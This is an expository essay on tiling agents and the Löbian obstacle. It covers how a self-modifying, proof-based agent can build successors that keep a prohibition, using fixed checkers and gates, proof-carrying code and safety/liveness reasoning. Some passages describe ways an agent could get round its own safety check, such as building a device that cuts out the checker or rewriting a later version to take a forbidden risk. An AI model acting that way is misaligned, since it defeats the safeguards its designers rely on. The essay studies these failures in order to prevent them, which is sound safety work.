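For 1-consistency, Pakhomov and Walsh construct an endless chain of theories using sentences φₙ. Each φₙ is the claim that, for some number *p*, a certain fragment of PA proves a false Σ1 statement by the proof numbered *p*, and that one can add reflection for Π2 statements to a weak base theory *p* − *n* times in succession. An agent whose theory includes φₙ can trust the theory with φₙ₊₁, because that theory needs one fewer reflection step. No such *p* exists, so every φₙ is false, but the theory can prove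 that *p* is larger than each actual number, so *p* − *n* never reaches zero. They show that all the Π2 theorems are true despite the false axiom, and these include the Σ1 theorems that an open-ended goal needs.

Łełyk and Walsh's more recent construction avoids the false axiom. Their guard is the condition that if a certain strong theory proves a Σ1 statement by a proof numbered *n* or less, the statement is true. Each theory has an extra axiom that the next theory is 1-consistent. Łełyk and Walsh prove that it is, so the axiom is true, and the whole chain is sound if the base theory is. A goal-seeking agent can therefore also have an endless line of successors with sound theories.

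Fallenstein's guard takes far less computation to confirm than Łełyk and Walsh's. For Fallenstein's, the agent decodes one number and checks whether it is a proof of a contradiction. For Łełyk and Walsh's, it has to find an example for each of the Σ1 statements concerned. One of these statements might be that some program halts, and the agent would have to run the program until it does. The time needed grows faster than any function that PA can prove to have a value for every input.

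Fallenstein and Soares's button shows why an open-ended goal cannot avoid delays like these. Imagine that each agent could prove its successor's theory 1-consistent within some time limit, which PA can prove is always finite. Each agent presses the button unless it finds, within a slightly longer limit, a proof that a later agent will press it. Every agent would then find such a proof and wait, so nobody would ever press the button. The first agent's theory would have proved a false Σ1 statement, which contradicts its assumed 1-consistency, so no such limit exists. In Łełyk and Walsh's chain, some agent runs out of time before it confirms the guard, and it presses the button.

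A prohibition-only agent has no such task to postpone. If each agent leaves every decision to the next, the levers stay where they are, and no gas escapes as long as the default outcome is harmless.

### Vouching for κ steps

The tiling paper also contains a repair that keeps the same theory for every generation, called *parametric polymorphism*. Programmers use this term for code that works in the same way for any type of data, and the repair uses proofs that work in the same way for any number. The theory T has an extra constant κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number. For every formula φ it has the axiom

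κ > 0 → (□φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1)).

If κ is positive and T proves a statement about κ, an agent that uses T may conclude that the statement holds for κ − 1.

In the room that keeps running, the agent may take an action after finding a T-proof that the action is safe for κ steps, meaning no gas appears at any of the next κ steps. Suppose building a successor takes one step, and a successor harmlessly switches itself off if it finds no proof. The parent can then argue in T as follows.

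1. If κ = 0, there is nothing to prove.
2. If κ > 0, no gas appears while I build the successor. The parent proves this directly.
3. The successor acts only after proving in T that its action is safe for κ steps. By the axiom, the action is safe for κ − 1 steps.
4. One step of building and κ − 1 steps afterwards make κ steps, so building the successor is safe for κ steps.

The parent loses one step of assurance when it trusts the successor, but one step has passed by the time the successor acts. The successor can therefore use the same theory and rule, and so can its own successors, without limit.

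T is consistent because its axioms are true whatever whole number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms are vacuously true, so all of T's theorems are true. If κ is 1, the new axioms require that whatever T proves about κ is true of 0, which was just shown. The same reasoning extends to every larger number by induction. Löb's theorem causes no contradiction, because T proves only that it is consistent if κ > 0, and it cannot prove that κ > 0.

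This repair suits prohibitions especially well because its action rule is already a condition on every time up to a bound. If T proves that an action is safe for κ steps, the theorem is true for every value of κ, so a person outside the system can conclude that no gas will ever escape. The repair cannot handle an open-ended goal such as eventually filling the tank. "The tank will be full within κ steps" would have to be true for κ = 0, so the agent could prove it only if the tank were already full. A goal with a fixed deadline is possible because the agent can treat it as a prohibition on an empty tank at any step from the deadline up to the bound.

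The designer has to write the rule in terms of κ. If the rule required a proof that no gas *ever* escapes, the parent could not supply one for its successor, even though the outside observer knows that none ever will. Each handover must also take at least one step. If the successor could act at the same moment as its parent, the parent could prove safety for only κ − 1 steps and would not satisfy its own rule.

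### Agents that maximise expected utility

The last repair does not use proofs. Demski and colleagues define trust for an agent that estimates probabilities and chooses whatever has the highest expected utility. An earlier version of the agent trusts a later one if it does not prefer to modify the later one. This requires much less of the earlier version than the proof-based setting requires of the parent, because it only has to judge that no available change looks better, not establish that the later version is safe.

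Demski and colleagues' agents use *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which recommends the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to before it made its observations. One form, UDT 1.1, chooses a complete policy at once, meaning a response to every possible observation. Demski and colleagues assume that rewards depend only on the agent's outward behavior, not on how the agent produces it. For any policy that involves self-modification, another behaves identically without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent has already settled everything its later versions will do, which breaks the Vingean principle.

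The other form, UDT 1.0, chooses each response separately. A first theorem assumes that the agent's choices are already well coordinated, and Demski and colleagues object that the result follows mostly from this assumption. In a second theorem, the agent instead reasons about its own decision rule without knowing which actions the rule will select. One of this theorem's five assumptions limits each self-modification to changing the response to a single observation and forbids it from forcing further self-modifications. The theorem therefore doesn't cover replacing the agent with a wholly new successor, the step that caused difficulty for the proof-based parent.

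Another assumption requires the agent to estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew what it would choose. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They also note that the agent has to form expectations about its own expectations, and they would like to use a probabilistic framework by Christiano and others to make this more rigorous. Fallenstein and Soares report that this framework is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems. Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches.

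These theorems apply to a prohibition if it is expressed as a penalty. Suppose the utility is −1 if gas escapes and 0 otherwise. The agent then picks the action with the lowest probability of gas, however high that probability is. If the safest option carries a 10% risk, the agent accepts it, whereas a prohibition-only agent would refuse to choose any option. Ties are also common with this utility, because all harmless levers score 0. The theorems show only that the agent does not *strictly* prefer a self-modification, so it may still modify itself when options tie.

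Suppose instead the designer forbids any action with more than a 1% probability of gas and lets the agent maximise utility among the rest. This rule can fail to tile for a reason unrelated to Löb's theorem. Say a light has a 1% chance of turning red, and pulling a certain lever while it is red is equally likely to fill the tank or release gas. Beforehand, the plan "pull this lever if the light turns red" carries a total risk of 0.5%, so the rule allows it. Once the light is red, the risk is 50% and the rule forbids pulling the lever. The earlier version of the agent therefore has a reason to rewrite the later version to pull it.

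Lowering the threshold to zero removes this conflict, because a plan has zero risk only if it has zero risk after every observation that might occur. But an agent that learns from experience will seldom assign zero probability to anything, so it would have to reject nearly every action, including doing nothing.

UDT 1.1 also removes the conflict if the threshold applies to the whole policy. The proof for UDT 1.1 still works if policies that behave identically have the same risk of gas. But in the example, the agent then commits to the risky plan at the start. If the light turns red, it pulls the lever even though it expects gas with 50% probability, which few people who ask for a prohibition would want to permit.

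Demski and colleagues also doubt, more generally, that a desirable property can tile by itself. An argument that a property persists relies on other features of the agent, such as its decision rule and its beliefs about that rule, and those features have to persist too. A designer who wants a probabilistic agent to keep a prohibition therefore has to specify much more than the prohibition.

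## Rules that keep the checker fixed

The inheritance rule changes what the parent has to prove, whereas the earlier repairs change the successor's theory, the period for which it must guarantee safety, or the kind of reasoning it does. The parent still pulls a lever only after proving that no gas will escape, but it may build a successor once it has established that the new program contains the same rule and the same checker.

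In 2013, a reader of the tiling paper proposed keeping the checker fixed, but asked whether this restriction was too severe, since no agent in the sequence could ever improve its logic.

### What the parent can learn from the code

Suppose the successor's program has an untrusted suggester, a checker, a driver that moves the levers and an installer that puts new programs in place. The suggester may be enormous, and anyone may have written it. The parent needs four facts:

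1. Only the driver can move a lever.
2. The driver moves lever *b* only when the checker has accepted a text as a T-proof of Safe(*b*).
3. The checker accepts a text only if it really is a T-proof of the statement in question.
4. Only the installer can overwrite the program or give another program access to the levers, and it does so only if the new program has the same driver, checker and installer, connected in the same way.

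All four are facts about a finite program. For the third, the parent shows that the checker compares every line of a text with the axioms and rules of T. For the others, it goes through the program's instructions and shows that none of them can break the arrangement. The parent never has to predict what the suggester will propose, so the argument is consistent with the Vingean principle.

The parent can then prove that □Safe(*b*) holds whenever the successor, or any later program in the line, pulls a lever *b*. This extends line 1 of its original argument to later generations, and it is all the inheritance rule requires. Under the definition in *Seeking Collaborators*, a description of a research project on tiling agents, a set of properties "tiles" if its presence in both predecessor and successor guarantees that no self-modification will change it. Having this checker is such a property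 because the designer wrote the installer to preserve the checker.

### What the parent has not proved

The parent knows that its successors will pull a lever only if there is a proof that the lever is harmless, but it doesn't know that no gas will escape. To conclude that, it would need line 2, "what the successor has proved safe is safe", which T still cannot prove. The inheritance rule avoids the Löbian obstacle only because it lets the parent build a successor without reaching that conclusion.

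If T is consistent, all its Π1 theorems are true, so a designer outside the system who believes T is consistent can conclude that every lever any agent in the line proves safe is safe. The designer also has to believe that the wiring diagram is correct and that the hardware runs the program as written. Trusting a single proof-based agent that builds nothing would take the same beliefs, so the successors require no extra trust from the designer. The first agent, however, has to go ahead without that trust.

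Whether the inheritance rule is safe depends on its exact wording. Suppose it requires the parent to prove "if the successor pulls *b*, then □Safe(*b*)", and the agents use PA*, the consistent theory that includes the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". PA* proves the false statement that it contains a proof of every sentence, including Safe(7). The parent can therefore show that *any* successor meets the requirement, even one with no checker that simply pulls lever 7. This version of the inheritance rule makes an agent with PA* unsafe, although the same agent was safe under the plain prohibition-only rule.

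The problem arises because "a proof exists" is a Σ1 statement, and a consistent theory can have false Σ1 theorems. The designer can remove it by instead requiring the parent to prove that, at every step, if the driver moves lever *b*, the successor's memory holds a text that the checker has accepted as a proof of Safe(*b*). A program can test this at each step of a computable room, so the statement is Π1, and consistency is again enough to ensure that it is true if proved. The successor that just pulls lever 7 has no such text in memory, so PA* cannot prove the statement about it.

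### What counts as the same checker

Keeping the checker fixed also keeps T fixed. If a lever releases gas only when a search finds a contradiction in T, no agent in the line will pull it, because T can't prove that the search will find none. A later suggester may prove in a stronger theory that the lever is harmless, but the checker will reject that proof. Even when both theories prove a statement, the proof in T may be far longer.

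T also contains the agents' description of the world, so a mistake in the wiring diagram will remain until someone outside the system corrects it. New information causes a similar difficulty. The designer can let the checker accept sensor readings as premises, but if a later agent invents a new instrument, the checker can't accept its readings.

What else the rule forbids depends on what "the same checker" means. The simplest installer compares the old and new checkers character by character. It would reject a checker that differs only in the name of a variable, or one that gives the same verdicts ten times faster.

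A more lenient installer could accept a different checker if someone proves that the new one accepts only what the old one accepts. This is a Π1 statement about two programs, and ordinary program verification can often prove it. The installer could also allow a more compact proof format, as long as the new checker comes with a routine that provably expands every accepted text into a T-proof in the old format.

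Some natural improvements would still fail this test. For example, a new checker might save time by accepting a proof that a T-proof of Safe(*b*) *exists* instead of the T-proof itself. To approve this checker, the installer would need a T-proof of "if □□Safe(*b*), then □Safe(*b*)" for every lever *b*. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove □Safe(7), which is false if T is consistent. The lenient installer therefore lets the agents rebuild the checker, but not make it rely on T more than it did at the start.

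Changes elsewhere in the program raise fewer problems. A commenter on the online essay *The inefficiency of theoretical discovery* (2013) gave an example that helps separate the two kinds of change. An AI controls a robotic arm in a box that contains baking tools, ingredients for a cake and a red button that kills a puppy. A "puppy safety module" vetoes any plan with a non-negligible chance of pressing the button. It also vetoes plans whose results it can't predict, such as throwing tools that might bounce off the walls. The commenter assumes that the module has no bugs.

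The cakes are poor, so the designers let the planner edit a copy of the AI's whole program, including the module, and switch to the copy if the module approves. The commenter asked whether the AI is now dangerous to the puppy, or safe but unable to improve. Someone answered that it would be safe but unable to improve effectively, because its designers had not built the module with self-modification in mind. The commenter then asked whether, if the program contained bubble sort, a slow sorting method, the module would really reject a copy that replaced it with merge sort, a much faster one.

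It need not. A textbook proof shows that both methods return the same list for every input. If timing makes no difference to what the AI does, the new program behaves exactly like the old one and is as safe as the old one was. The proof doesn't mention puppies and doesn't assume that anything provable is true. A module that compares a change with leaving the program alone can therefore approve this one. (A module that demanded an absolute proof that the AI will never press the button could not approve it if the AI's later decisions depend on proofs. But such a module could not justify the unchanged program either.)

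Timing usually matters. If the planner stops after a minute, a faster sort lets it consider more plans, and it may choose one the old program would never have reached. The sorting methods' equivalence then no longer shows that the two programs behave alike, and the puppy's safety depends on the module's check of the new plans. The inheritance rule handles this case easily because the sort lies outside the checker. The commenter's last question was whether the module could approve the changes needed for *significant* improvement. Under the inheritance rule, it could approve better planners, search methods and recipes, but not a module that can verify the safety of more plans.

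### Why building agents becomes a special case

The inheritance rule applies one test to pulling levers and another to building agents. It would be tidier to have a single test, but the obvious attempt fails completely. Suppose an action *x* passes if it is safe or if T proves that it passes:

ψ(*x*) ↔ Safe(*x*) ∨ □ψ(*x*)

This rule is meant to let a parent rely on a successor's proof without having to infer that the action is safe. But T now proves □ψ(*x*) → ψ(*x*), because □ψ(*x*) is one of the two ways to pass. By Löb's theorem, T proves ψ(*x*) for every *x*, including lever 7, so the rule forbids nothing. Apart from the mention of safety, ψ(*x*) is Henkin's sentence "I am provable", which is always provable.

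Section 5.3 of the tiling paper describes how a boundary between the agent and the world removes the problem. In a version for prohibitions, the rule has two clauses:

- An *external* action, such as pulling a lever, passes if it leads to no gas.
- An *internal* action, which changes the agent's own program, passes if the new program takes only actions that T proves will pass.

For lever 7, "passes" now means only Safe(7), which T refutes. For a rewrite, the parent can prove the second clause by reading the new program, as it did above.

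Under the original version, which has a goal G in place of "no gas", an agent may turn itself into a program that only replaces itself with a copy, over and over, and never brings about G. Each replacement passes if T proves that the next one passes, and by the reasoning about Henkin's sentence, T proves that they all do. An agent with only a prohibition may also turn itself into this program, but that doesn't break the prohibition, because the program releases no gas.

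Yudkowsky and Herreshoff nevertheless reject the boundary. Their *naturalistic principle* requires an agent to treat itself as part of the world. One of their reasons is that real changes cross any such boundary. A new processor starts as an object in the room and becomes part of the agent when the agent plugs it in, and it's not clear which clause should apply to this action. Their other reason is safety, since an agent whose rules forbid some internal change could build an external machine to make the change for it.

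The inheritance rule is open to this second objection if it covers only the effects of a lever or a machine. Suppose the levers do not lock, and the agent considers building a clockwork device that will open the agent's case in an hour and cut out the checker. If the first clause covers everything that follows, including the agent's later actions, the agent can't approve the device. But it can't approve pulling lever 2 either, because it would have to prove that all its later decisions are safe, which again requires line 2. If the first clause covers only what would happen if the agent did nothing more, the agent can pull lever 2. It can also build the device, because cutting out the checker releases no gas by itself, but an hour later the agent has no checker and may pull lever 7.

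The designer can close this gap by applying both tests to every action. The first test is that no gas would escape if the agents did nothing more. The second is that the levers can still move only through the checker after the action. Lever 2 passes both tests, the clockwork device fails the second, and a new processor passes if the checker still controls the levers. The rule no longer depends on whether an action counts as building an agent.

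The difficulty is now in the second test, where the agent has to prove that no device in the room can move a lever without going through the checker. In a room with ten levers, it can do this by listing the devices. In a larger world, T would need to describe every route by which the agent's actions could lead to gas, including routes through machines and people that nobody thinks of as the agent's successors.

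### Gates that the parent can prove safe

The parent can sometimes show that the line of successors is safe, as well as that the checker persists. A program's *gate* is the part that tests each proposed action and decides whether it may go ahead. The parent needs to prove only once that every action that passes the test is safe, and then it doesn't need to trust anything else in the successor.

The smallest example is a table with ten rows that marks each lever as allowed or forbidden. Suppose the parent has traced all ten wires and marks every lever except lever 7 as allowed. Before the successor moves a lever, its gate looks the lever up in the table. The parent has a proof of Safe(*b*) for each of the nine allowed levers, and together these prove that every lever the gate allows is safe. So the parent may build the successor even under the plain prohibition-only rule. The successor can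 use any reasoning, even an inconsistent theory, because the gate's decision depends only on the table.

This gate can allow only levers that the parent has already traced. A gate that checks proofs can allow others, but the parent then needs a stronger theory than the gate's. Let S be PA plus the wiring diagram, and let the parent use S + Con(S). The table shows what the parent has to prove about each kind of gate for the prohibition "no gas at any time".

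| The gate allows lever *b* if | The parent has to prove | Can it? |
|---|---|---|
| *b* is on a list | Safe(*b*) for every lever on the list | Yes, after tracing those levers |
| a fixed wire-tracing routine finds no route to the gas valve | that the routine never misses a route | Yes, by ordinary program verification |
| the checker accepts an S-proof of Safe(*b*) | that S is consistent | Yes, this is one of its axioms |
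| the checker accepts a proof of Safe(*b*) in S + Con(S) | that S + Con(S) is consistent | No, by Gödel's second theorem |

The third gate works well with the inheritance rule. The first agent, using S + Con(S), can prove that every lever the successor pulls is safe. If the successor's installer requires all later programs to keep the same gate, the proof covers the whole line of successors. The first agent can therefore approve the line under the plain prohibition-only rule, without help from a designer. Unlike the finite descent from T₇ to T₀, this arrangement loses strength only once, because every later gate uses S. However, no later agent can pull a lever that only the first agent's stronger theory proves harmless.

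Engineers use gates of this kind in *proof-carrying code*. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, describe how an operating system's kernel, the part with full control over the machine, can run a program from an untrusted source. The kernel publishes a safety policy, and anyone who wants it to run a program supplies the machine code and a formal proof that the code obeys the policy. The supplier has to find the proof, which may be hard. The kernel only has to validate the proof, and can then run the code without checking each step.

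A typical policy limits which words of memory a program may read or write, or how much processor time it may use. The method has been used for network packet filters, small programs that select network traffic for an application. Necula reported in 1997 that filters made this way were faster than similar ones made with other techniques, and were formally guaranteed to obey the operating system's policy.

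Necula also proved that the encodings of the policy and the proofs, and the procedure for validating them, are adequate, meaning they faithfully represent the intended logic. The parent needs this proof about its gate, and here a person supplies it by reasoning about the gate from outside. The first systems still assumed some rules about programs without proof. Andrew Appel's *foundational* proof-carrying code reduces these assumptions by proving such rules as lemmas from a definition of what the machine's instructions do.

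Proof-carrying code shows that a small fixed checker can admit programs its builders have never seen. But the incoming programs don't approve other programs in the kernel's place. Suppose someone submitted a complete new kernel, with its own validator for the same logic, and the policy had to hold for everything the new kernel later admitted. The safety proof would have to establish that whatever the new validator accepts obeys the policy. If the proof uses the same logic as the validator, this is line 2 again. The problem doesn't arise in practice because the old kernel still checks every program.

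### A gate that changes through a higher gate

The interpreter in Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* relaxes the requirement that the gate stay fixed. The earlier multiplication and doubling examples changed the interpreter, but Amin's design also allows changes to the standards a gate uses to decide.

She arranges interpreters in a tower. The user's program runs at level 0, and an interpreter at level 1 determines what its instructions do. That interpreter is itself a program, which runs under the rules of level 2, and so on. The rule for applying functions is stored as data at level 1, so changing it changes how level 0 behaves. A gate at each boundary checks requested changes. The gate between levels 0 and 1 applies a policy stored at level 1, which here requires a proof that the change is a conservative extension. A program can also request a change to that policy, but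 the request has to pass the gate between levels 1 and 2.

If every change admitted by a single gate preserves everything that worked just before it, then the interpreter still does everything it did at the start, however many changes have been made. Amin's overall guarantee is that the system is always a conservative extension of the one it began as.

The guarantee is sure to survive a change of policy if the higher gate requires a proof that the new policy admits only conservative extensions. Many new policies would pass, including any that is stricter than the old one and any that applies a fixed test with a correctness proof. But if the new policy were to accept any change that a proof in logic K shows to be a conservative extension, the higher gate would need a proof that K is right whenever it proves a change to be one. If that proof must also be in K, Löb's theorem rules it out, unless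 K already proves every change of this kind acceptable.

Adding more levels doesn't help with that, because something has to check the proofs at each level. In Amin's example, the proofs are written for Lean, a program that checks formal mathematics, and a small part of Lean called the kernel checks them all. She describes this mechanical kernel as the only part that remains trusted. The tower therefore lets a system change its policies as well as its behavior, but it keeps one checker fixed, as the inheritance rule does. It offers a much wider choice of what that checker enforces than a single gate does.

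### Checking each successor or trusting the method

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student who had worked on program verification, argued in the discussion of *The inefficiency of theoretical discovery* that if direct verification works this well, perhaps nobody needs a general theory of how one prover can trust another. Benja Fallenstein disagreed. Fallenstein was then a researcher on mathematical models of behavior at Bristol University and had attended two MIRI workshops (Muehlhauser, 2013, *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*).

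Steinhardt asked for a concrete case and offered one. A program repeatedly chooses an action, updates its record of the state of the world and computes a utility. When deciding whether to replace the function that chooses actions, it tries to prove that from some step onwards the new version's utility will always be higher than the old version's would have been. This may be undecidable for arbitrary functions, but the program can pick a new function that is easy to reason about.

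Steinhardt described a method in which a program divides all possible states of the world into a finite number of groups and draws an arrow from one group to another if any state in the first could lead to any state in the second. Some arrows will overstate the risk, because most states in the first group may never lead to the second. But if no path of arrows leads from the starting group to a group that contains a disaster, the disaster can't happen. Because the diagram is finite, a computer can search all of it. Steinhardt pointed out that such techniques had been very successful with fairly complex systems.

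He also accepted that an agent can't approve a successor just because the successor will only do what it proves safe. He called that strategy naive and said approval requires a more substantive proof. In his view, MIRI was developing a whole branch of logic to rescue the naive strategy when better ones were available.

Fallenstein replied that Steinhardt used the same naive reasoning. Steinhardt had suggested that an AI could simply require a proof of safety for every modification, presumably because a modification with such a proof is safe. Fallenstein thought this was a perfectly good reason and wanted the AI to be able to use it too.

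The AI would need it because nobody at the start of a long line of successors can examine the design of the millionth. Fallenstein imagined a descendant that turns whatever it finds in the world into computers, and asked how a state diagram drawn today could show that those computers will do no harm.

In a further reply about Steinhardt's choice of examples, the writer, apparently Paul Christiano, made the related point that verifiers succeed with ordinary programs, but simple Gödelian arguments rule out the desired kind of proof for programs that search for proofs. He added that most interesting methods of reasoning are harder to prove things about than a simple proof search.

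Steinhardt has the stronger argument about individual changes. Replacing a sorting method, adding a controller with a finite diagram, or installing a gate with a table requires only the kind of proof he described. Fallenstein conceded that there was no example of the obstacle blocking a realistic self-improving AI, since nobody could yet write down a realistic self-improving AI. The examples were toy models of agents that reason in logic.

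Fallenstein's point about the millionth agent applies to any method that requires someone to understand each new design. The inheritance rule partly answers it. The first agent verifies the gate directly, as Steinhardt would want, and because every later design has to keep the gate, nobody has to understand the millionth agent's planner. Reasoning about the millionth agent still has to go through every generation in between, but each step relies on a fact about the installer instead of a belief that a smarter agent's proofs are true. Fallenstein also wanted a way for the agents to improve the gate's own logic and still know that the result is safe, which the rule can't provide.

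Another participant suggested dropping proofs and testing each proposed successor in a simulation. But testing leaves some chance of error at every step, and these chances accumulate. If each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a million rewrites is about 63%. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky's announcement of the tiling paper, gives this as the reason for being interested in something like proof. The aim was to avoid adding a significant, independent risk with each self-modification, not to reach absolute certainty. A fixed gate does well by this standard because a flaw in it is a single risk shared by all generations, though if the flaw exists, every generation is exposed to it.

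By the end of the exchange, Fallenstein and Steinhardt agreed on where they differed. Fallenstein thought that Löb's theorem does not apply to ordinary human reasoning, but that such reasoning is too unreliable for an AI that has to approve a very large number of changes to itself. Fallenstein knew of no way to get the necessary confidence except formal proof. Steinhardt thought some method closer to human reasoning would probably be both exempt from the theorem and safe enough, though neither of them could present such a method.

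## How prohibitions combine and pass from one successor to the next

A fixed gate approves acts one at a time, but a designer wants a conclusion about everything a long line of agents will ever do. For many prohibitions, if each act is safe, the whole sequence is safe. This reasoning can fail for an open-ended goal, which may never be achieved even if every agent follows its rule.

### Safety properties and liveness properties

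Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, describe a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states. (If a program stops, its last state repeats forever.) A *property* is a set of runs, and a program has the property if all its runs belong to the set. Alpern and Schneider define two kinds of property:

- P is a *safety property* if every run outside P has a finite beginning that nothing can repair. However the run continues from there, it stays outside P.
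- P is a *liveness property* if every finite beginning has some continuation that puts the whole run in P.

"No gas at any time" is a safety property, because nothing can undo an escape of gas. "The tank is full at some time" is a liveness property, because an empty tank might still fill at the next step. Adding a deadline turns the tank property into a safety property, because once a run misses the deadline, nothing later can make it satisfy the property.

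These definitions do not always match everyday use. "The alarm must not ring infinitely often" sounds like a prohibition, but it is a liveness property, since an alarm that has rung a thousand times may never ring again. "The tank fills, and no gas escapes before it does" combines a safety property with a liveness property, and Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is a combination of this sort.

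Safety and liveness properties call for different proofs. To prove a safety property, one looks for an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. To prove a liveness property, one looks for a quantity that keeps falling until the desired event happens and that cannot fall forever.

### The first breach

An invariant can preserve a prohibition through any number of successors. Suppose the levers never lock and a line of agents works in the room under the inheritance rule. The room is *secure* at a given moment if, with no further action by the agents, no gas would ever escape and the checker would stay in control. The checker is in control if nobody can move a lever or change the agents' program until it has accepted a proof that the room will still be secure afterwards.

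If the room is secure at the start, no gas ever escapes:

1. Suppose gas does escape at some step. A room with escaping gas is not secure, so there is a first step at which the room stops being secure.
2. Waiting did not cause this. If the room would stay free of gas and under the checker's control with no further acts, that is still true one step later.
3. So one of the agents' acts caused it. Just before that act the room was secure, so the checker was in control and had accepted a proof that the room would be secure afterwards.
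4. What the checker accepts is true, so the room was secure after the act. This contradicts the choice of that step as the first failure.

The argument does not depend on which agent acted, so it covers the millionth successor as well as the first. It also covers an endless line of agents, because any release of gas would happen after a finite number of steps.

The argument relies on three premises about the checks. The checks have to be sound, which they may not be if T is inconsistent or the wiring diagram leaves out a pipe. They also have to cover all the effects of an act given the state of the room when it is performed. Suppose levers 2 and 4 each release a harmless liquid, but the two liquids together produce gas. A proof that lever 4 is harmless in an untouched room doesn't show that it is safe to pull after lever 2. Finally, the checker has to remain intact, which is why the definition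 of "secure" excludes a room containing a clockwork device that will disconnect the checker in an hour.

An agent that uses T can follow the argument as far as line 3. Line 4 uses reflection again, so only a designer outside the system, or a first agent with a stronger theory than the gate's, can complete the argument. If the room is computable and a program can tell from its current state whether the checker is in control, then "the room is secure" is a Π1 statement, and line 4 requires only that T is consistent and describes the room correctly.

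The argument does not work for the alarm. Suppose each agent proves that it will ring the alarm once and then hand over to a successor. Each agent rings it only finitely often, but an endless line of them rings it infinitely often. No ring is the first breach, because the alarm could still have stayed silent forever after it.

### Why the button stays unpressed

The same gap explains the *procrastination paradox*, in which Fallenstein and Soares's agent leaves a button for its next version to press at every step. The agents have not failed at any step, because the next version could still press the button, so there is no act that a check should have stopped.

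Two chains of assurances show the difference. For the button, let *r*ₙ be the assurance "someone presses the button at step *n* or later". Each agent bases its assurance on the next one:

*r*ₙ ↔ (someone presses at step *n*) or *r*ₙ₊₁

If every *r*ₙ is true and nobody ever presses the button, all these equivalences hold. The assurances support one another, but they are all false in fact. For the gas, let *q*ₙ be the assurance "no gas at step *n* or later":

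*q*ₙ ↔ (no gas at step *n*) and *q*ₙ₊₁

Here, if *q*₀ is true, there is no gas at step 0 and *q*₁ is true, so there is no gas at step 1 and *q*₂ is true, and so on. A chain that starts with "safe" is therefore always correct. The only possible error is that every agent withholds the assurance although no gas ever escapes.

The essay *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* constructs the chain of agents in the button example using a reflective oracle instead of formal proofs. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult it. The oracle can consistently assign probability 1, at every step, to "this agent or a later one presses the button" even though no agent presses it.

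A commenter on the essay points out that the agents' reasoning has inductive steps but no base case. The paradox disappears if the chain of successors has to end. For example, each agent could pass on a counter one lower than its own, and an agent that receives zero would have to press the button. The counter is the decreasing quantity that a liveness proof needs, but the first agent has to choose the starting value, which amounts to setting a deadline.

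Another commenter doubts that a real agent could keep passing a task on forever. A machine that eventually wears out could not, but if it expected to last forever, it might postpone the task until it wore out.

In Fallenstein and Soares's formal version of the procrastination paradox, the agent has two actions. Pressing the button scores 1, and waiting scores whatever the agent's own policy achieves at the next step. An agent whose theory includes full trust in itself proves that waiting is at least as good as pressing, so it waits. An agent that uses ZFC can't prove this, so it takes the fallback action, which is to press the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore see the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the paradox, and warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

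An agent that has only prohibitions loses nothing by postponing, but it still can't use the self-trusting theory. That theory is inconsistent, so the argument about the first breach would fail at line 4.

### Several prohibitions in one agent

Suppose the designer adds a second prohibition, "the floor must never flood". The agent can combine a proof that lever 2 releases no gas with a proof that it causes no flood to prove that it does neither. Alpern and Schneider show that requiring two safety properties together gives another safety property, so the argument about the first breach covers the combined rule.

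Liveness properties do not combine in this way. "From some time on, the light stays on" and "from some time on, the light stays off" are both liveness properties, but no run satisfies both. Alpern and Schneider report in a footnote that the computer scientist Gordon Plotkin disliked their definition for this reason.

Even compatible goals can interfere with each other. Suppose the tank should end up full and the floor clean. One lever fills the tank but spills water on the floor, and another cleans the floor with water from the tank. The agent can prove that each lever achieves one of the goals, but whichever lever it pulls second undoes the result of the first, so the two proofs do not combine into a plan for achieving both.

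Interrupting an agent also doesn't break a prohibition it has kept so far, provided that halting is itself safe. If a run releases no gas, no initial part of it does either, so enforcing a rule against flooding can halt the agent at any point without breaching the rule against gas, as long as a halted agent leaves the room secure. The same interruption might, however, prevent the agent from ever achieving a goal such as filling the tank. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), concludes that a designer can break a complicated policy into simple ones and give each its own enforcement mechanism. Together, the mechanisms enforce all the simple policies.

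The combined rule may be too strict to be useful. In the original room, prohibiting gas leaves nine levers. If the pump on lever 3 is noisy, also prohibiting noise leaves eight, none of which fills the tank. Schneider mentions the extreme case, a policy that rules out every run and so violates no prohibition of this kind.

Removing options can break some prohibitions. Suppose a visitor who sees only the light must not be able to tell from it whether the tank is full. If the light and the tank vary independently, all four combinations are possible and the visitor learns nothing about the tank. If a second rule then excludes "light on, tank empty" and "light off, tank full", the visitor can tell from the light whether the tank is full. Schneider explains that a secrecy rule like the first is not a property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, because it compares possible runs, and no single run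 can satisfy or violate it.

### Two agents and a shared limit

Combining two prohibitions in one agent is easier than combining two agents that each obey the same prohibition. Suppose the room's power supply can deliver 100 units, and if the agents draw more than that in total, a valve opens and releases the gas. Each agent may draw up to 60 units. Agent A proves that drawing 60 is safe as long as B draws no more than 40, and B proves the same with the roles reversed. If both draw 60, the total is 120 and the valve opens. Both proofs are correct, but neither agent met the condition in the other's proof.

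*Assume-guarantee reasoning* makes such conditions explicit. Each part of a system guarantees something about its own behavior, provided that an assumption about the other parts holds. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) proves a theorem about when such specifications combine. The main requirements are that the guarantees together imply every assumption and the property the designer wants for the whole system. In the power example, "A draws at most 60" does not imply B's assumption, "A draws at most 40", so the designer can find the mistake before running the agents. If each agent guarantees to draw at most 50, or one guarantees at most 60 and the other at most 40, the guarantees imply the assumptions and the total never exceeds 100.

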